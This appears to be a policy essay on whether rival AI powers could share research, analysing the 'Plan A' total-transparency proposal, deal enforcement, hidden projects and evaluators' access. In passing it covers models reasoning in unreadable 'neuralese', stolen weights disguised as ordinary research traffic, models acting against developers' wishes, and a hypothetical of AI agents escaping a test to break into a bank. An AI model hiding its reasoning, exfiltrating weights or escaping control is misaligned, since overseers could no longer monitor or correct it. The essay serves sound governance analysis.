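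Finishing the race sooner could reduce the total risk of war through misjudgement. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, it adds up to about 33 per cent over twenty years but only 18 per cent over ten. But if hurrying doubles the yearly risk to 4 per cent, the total over ten years is also about 33 per cent, and the benefit disappears.

The best answer to Kreps is that most of the clarity in her argument comes from the openness she assumes, and a faster race could reduce that openness. A government that thinks it is about to win, or fears sabotage, has more reason to hide its results. Rivals would also have less time to check what they were told. Kreps concedes that a state could be at a disadvantage if it disclosed its progress and its rival did not. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection, warns that speed would also make accidents more likely.

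Her historical comparison further weakens the case for speed. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba all took place after the United States had built the bomb, and the last two after the Soviet Union had too. Governments still did not know how many weapons their rivals had or what they would risk a war over. Similarly, if Alder announced that it had built AGI, Birch's government would still have to guess how capable the system was, how many copies Alder was running and what it planned to do with them.

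Kreps also expects AGI to take another 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will match or exceed people at work that needs only a computer, unless governments make a serious effort to prevent it. If he is even roughly right, speeding up could shorten the wait only slightly. Companies could still publish the test results and training figures that Kreps has in mind without speeding up.

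## Could rivals agree to open their research to each other?

A developer that publishes alone learns nothing about its rivals in return, and can't prove to them that it has shown its best work. An agreement to exchange research could solve both problems if each side saw nearly all of the other's work and could check that nothing important was missing. In July 2026 a small American research group proposed such an agreement between the United States and China. The proposal would make cheating in known data centres very difficult. But the deal could still collapse, and nobody could then make the published methods secret again.

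### What Plan A would open

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes, year by year, how governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In 2025 Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their test results and safety arguments, which would have left most methods secret. Plan A goes much further and centres on total research transparency, in which rivals let each other see all their frontier AI research and the public sees nearly all of it.

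A supplement, the *AI 2040 transparency plan*, explains how this would work. Companies would train models in research data centres and serve customers from separate ones. American and Chinese auditors would make sure the research centres logged everything they did. Model weights, some training data and some technical settings would go into a sealed store that not even the company's own researchers could look inside. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a second store. Anyone in the world could request material from the second store, and whatever the centre sent out would also go into a public record. Members of the public could also buy computing time in the research centres and run their own experiments on half-trained models.

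To protect the weights, each centre would limit outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. This limit would be a weak barrier for a model of modest size, since one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take only 23 days to send. But the public record would include a copy of everything that left, so a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research.

Customers' conversations would also stay private, at least in principle. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that governments could easily read what passed through the monitored centres, and that the plan promises to delete data immediately for only a tiny share of use. The project replied that Plan A would still work if a much larger share were private.

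The supplement compares total research transparency with three alternatives. Its estimates of how much would leak are rough guesses by people who say they are not security experts.

| Arrangement | Who sees new methods | New models? | Share of new methods that leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site; others get edited reports | Yes | 47% |
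| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave or send messages | Yes | 14% |
| Shutdown | Nobody, because large-scale research stops | No | – |

Filtered transparency would still leak almost half, mainly because researchers would remember ideas after they went home. The project accepts the extra leakage of full openness because it fears bad regulation more than hidden projects, and thinks regulators will make better decisions if outside experts can examine the evidence.

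### How the two governments would decide what to ban

In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model pick up new skills on the job. Experts abroad see this in the public logs and argue about it. The technique would be very valuable, but developers rely on testing a model before they release it, and those tests are less reliable if the model keeps learning afterwards. Chinese regulators think the technique is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and exchange threats until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries.

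The critique objects that this isn't much of a procedure, because agreements normally restrict how the parties may bargain, as the World Trade Organization's rules on disputes do. It asks whether the plan is "to have a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The project replied that bargaining with good information is still better than what happens now, and that it would welcome a better procedure. This is a fair answer to someone comparing Plan A with the present, but it would do less to persuade a government deciding whether to sign. That government would want to know what would protect its economy if it lost a dispute.

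Companies would also have less reason to develop dangerous methods. The supplement's example is "neuralese", in which a model reasons in numbers that people can't read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose readable reasoning, but a company that fears its competitors are working on neuralese has to work on it too. If competitors received every new method immediately, a company would gain little from developing neuralese first. It could still win some customers before the others caught up, and a government might want the method for its army anyway.

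In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded that July, Kokotajlo also argues that a company audited once a month could do what it liked between visits. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are more tempted to cheat the longer their newest capabilities stay hidden. Live public logs would cut the delay in detection to almost nothing, but only at sites the other side knew about.

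### What would hold the deal together

The two governments would therefore have to find nearly all the chips. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them. Customer records would help investigators trace those already sold. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent. Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres open to inspectors from both countries. The two governments would together raise a shared limit on AI capability.

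Plan A would slow the search for better algorithms and let most progress come from adding chips, because a hidden project can copy a published algorithm but not a data centre. The danger is that if the deal broke down after several years, both countries would have far more chips than when they signed. Kokotajlo suggests that a final sprint that would have taken a year in 2029 might take a month in 2033.

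His answer is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal. New chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. Or the United States might build its new centres in Mongolia and China might build its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's centres without attacking the other's home territory. Hendrycks and colleagues envisage sabotage aimed at a bid for dominance. This threat would cover all the new computing power, and the two countries would set up the means of carrying it out together in advance.

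Neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, because the victim would still hold its codes. But a country would lose less than its rival if it had hidden chips or if its economy depended less on AI. According to the critique, such a country might destroy everyone's chips when doing so gave it an advantage.

A country might also let a breach pass rather than carry out the threat and wreck its own economy, an objection that the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, drew from the AI researcher Tom Davidson. Suppose the United States rates the harm of losing its new data centres at 30 and the harm of domination by China at 100. It should destroy the chips only if it thinks a breach has more than a 30 per cent chance of leading to domination. If its economy later depends on AI so heavily that the loss would be 60, China can get away with breaches that carry twice the risk.

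Kokotajlo wants destroying data centres to have serious enough consequences that nobody would do it over a tariff. He would leave lesser disputes to ordinary diplomacy. He concedes that a president who was confident about safety might go ahead with superintelligence, and that nobody might dare to stop it.

Davidson would prefer a deal that restricts chips and lets software improve, because a country that broke it would still need years to build data centres. Kokotajlo is sympathetic to this idea, though he points out nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Such a deal would also fit badly with total research transparency, since hidden projects could use each published improvement.

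### Why Ajeya Cotra wants it

Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she supports total research transparency because of METR's experience producing its *Frontier Risk Report*, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions about their systems.

METR had to show in advance that each question was obviously linked to the risk that a model might act against its developers' wishes. It could ask whether a model reasoned in neuralese, and all four companies said theirs did not. It couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail, so it had little chance of discovering a problem it had not already thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors.

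Lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could also remove information from the report. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence. When a wider group saw it, they raised many points that the first group had missed. In a separate exercise, one METR employee spent three weeks testing systems inside a company and could not give his manager any hint of how it was going.

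Cotra argues that total research transparency would let outsiders look first and decide afterwards what was important. It would also let them enforce vague rules. For example, many companies say they try not to put too much training pressure on their models' written reasoning, and several have admitted applying too much by accident. Researchers at a competing company could see such a lapse in the logs and complain at once.

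She concedes that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and that the United States would surrender a large part of its lead over China. The US advantage in chips would probably shrink too. She expects the eventual arrangement to be more limited and to rely on outside auditors.

Her experience is good evidence that evaluators need much freer access than they now get, but weaker evidence that everyone else needs it, because a larger team of auditors with full access to the company could have asked most of the questions METR was not allowed to ask. She is also writing mainly about whether outsiders can judge AI systems, so her experience can't show how Beijing would react to seeing American research. The supplement also admits that full openness might discourage some useful safety work. A company might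 avoid testing for bad behaviour if it could not keep an embarrassing result private.

### Hidden projects and small laboratories

The project's supplement on hidden projects, which a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear evidence of a violation. A reply on the project's behalf, under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, says that such a hidden effort would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 per cent chance of matching top human experts undetected before 2040.

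These odds depend on how much the deal slows the improvement of algorithms, because the hidden project could read whatever the open ones published. With a thirtieth of the chips, it would need algorithms thirty times as efficient to compensate. If published methods kept improving threefold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024, the hidden project would have those algorithms in about three years. If the deal slowed the improvement to 40 per cent a year, it would take about ten.

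Kokotajlo replies that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly should be even more afraid of today's situation, where companies with far more chips face no such limits. That is a strong argument for controlling chips, but it doesn't show that publishing methods is better than letting only inspectors see them.

Other countries and small laboratories would also read the published research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that somebody will publish a learning algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controlling large data centres useless. The commenter thinks free publication caused most of the progress in AI so far, citing the transformer. The commenter would instead have Chinese and American officials sit in each other's laboratories, but allow only researchers with security clearance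 to learn new methods and make sharing them a crime.

Another commenter asks what would happen if the researchers under that system found such an algorithm. Both governments would know it, and either could run it in secret. The project replies that limiting what scientists may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that it is open to a stricter plan with enough political support.

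Neither side has much evidence about how likely such an algorithm is. Another participant in the discussion claims that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress works only at large scale. If that is right, most publications would help small laboratories very little, but one exception could defeat the plan. Atoms for Peace caused similar trouble by helping a country outside the race.

### If the deal collapsed

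The reply that gives a hidden project a 10 per cent chance also gives the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or badly weakening before 2040. Arms control agreements often fail sooner than their drafters hope. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. He thinks the countries should use the time the deal gives them within a decade or two.

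If Plan A collapsed, the two countries could destroy the new data centres, but they could not take back years of published methods. The former leader would have a much smaller lead than before. Suppose Alder was twelve months ahead of Birch when they signed and needed six months for safety work. After years of sharing all research, Alder might be only one month ahead. If it still needed six months, it could no longer finish the safety work without losing its lead.

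The project argues that the years under the deal would still be useful for safety research. If researchers learned enough to reduce the remaining safety work to two weeks, Alder could finish it within a one-month lead and stay first, though with much less time to spare than before. Birch would also have less reason to fear domination, and the project counts a narrower gap between countries as one of the plan's main benefits. The timing of a collapse therefore matters a great deal, because if the deal failed after one year, the secrets could already be published with most of the safety work undone.

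### Would either government sign?

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors while the United States kept its bombs. Plan A avoids that problem by opening both countries at once, but the country in the lead would still give up more. The project expects China to want a deal because it is behind. The critique argues that Chinese leaders may not feel they are losing anything, since it puts the American lead in AI models at only about eight months and China is ahead in batteries, drones, industrial robots and electricity production. The project answers that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

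That is reasonable, but it may leave only a short period when both governments are willing. Mowshowitz discusses the objection that China would accept nothing less than equality while the United States would insist on staying ahead. The project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same.

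### Narrower arrangements

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more modest proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate its pace, and governments to cooperate internationally. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. The Indian news outlet ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the whole industry did not need to slow down.

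Embedded evaluators could ask the open-ended questions that METR could not, without giving methods to competitors. They might reassure the public and perhaps other American companies. The Chinese government has little reason to trust an American evaluator whom an American company has let in, so reassuring Beijing would probably require Chinese auditors too, as in filtered transparency. The companies could also withdraw their September commitments.

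Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that companies publish more about the science behind their models' capabilities and about how far AI has automated their own research. It presents this as a return to recent practice. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and in 2022 Google published formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power. Such formulas would help a rival plan its next training run. Figures on automation would help a rival much less, and could give everyone warning that an intelligence explosion was beginning.

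Incident reports reveal even less about methods. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and a New York law with a similar requirement takes effect in January 2027. Other developers can learn from an accident if they hear about it, but reporting accidents does not require a company to slow down.

The United States and China have taken a small step of this kind. Axios and Reuters reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November, so in early October it was too soon to judge whether either would use the channel candidly.

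A channel for explaining accidents could still be valuable in a crisis. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank's computers, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. A quick and believable explanation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents for much the same reason, and neither had to reveal how its weapons worked. But the channel wouldn't let either country see the other's research, so it couldn't show that a rival had slowed down.

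Inspections that could show this will need better technology. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, argues that research now could make later agreements cheaper and less of a security risk to the countries that accept them. Governments can fund that research without first agreeing on how much to publish.

### Wæver's test

Ole Wæver, a political scientist at the University of Copenhagen, spoke at the 2025 Open World Conference about applying Bohr's ideas to AI, quantum computing and climate engineering. For each technology, he asks whether the dangers multiply when more people can use it or whether transparency helps people avoid them, rather than assuming that openness always makes countries safer. He would consider the effects on both crises and long-term arms races before choosing a form of openness.

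Plan A keeps model weights sealed because anyone with enough chips can run a stolen model, which multiplies the dangers. Live logs of what each data centre is doing should help to prevent an arms race, because neither country has to guess whether the other is cheating. The logs are riskier in a crisis, because if they showed that one country had started an intelligence explosion, the other might have only weeks to decide whether to destroy the new data centres.

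Whether rivals could agree to open their methods to each other depends on how many chips a dangerous system needs. As long as only large, inspected data centres can train one, few people can misuse a published method, and many can help spot its dangers. Alexander expects better chips and algorithms to eventually let ordinary university equipment train such a system, perhaps within a few decades. Governments could stop publishing new methods before then, but everyone would still have the ones already published.
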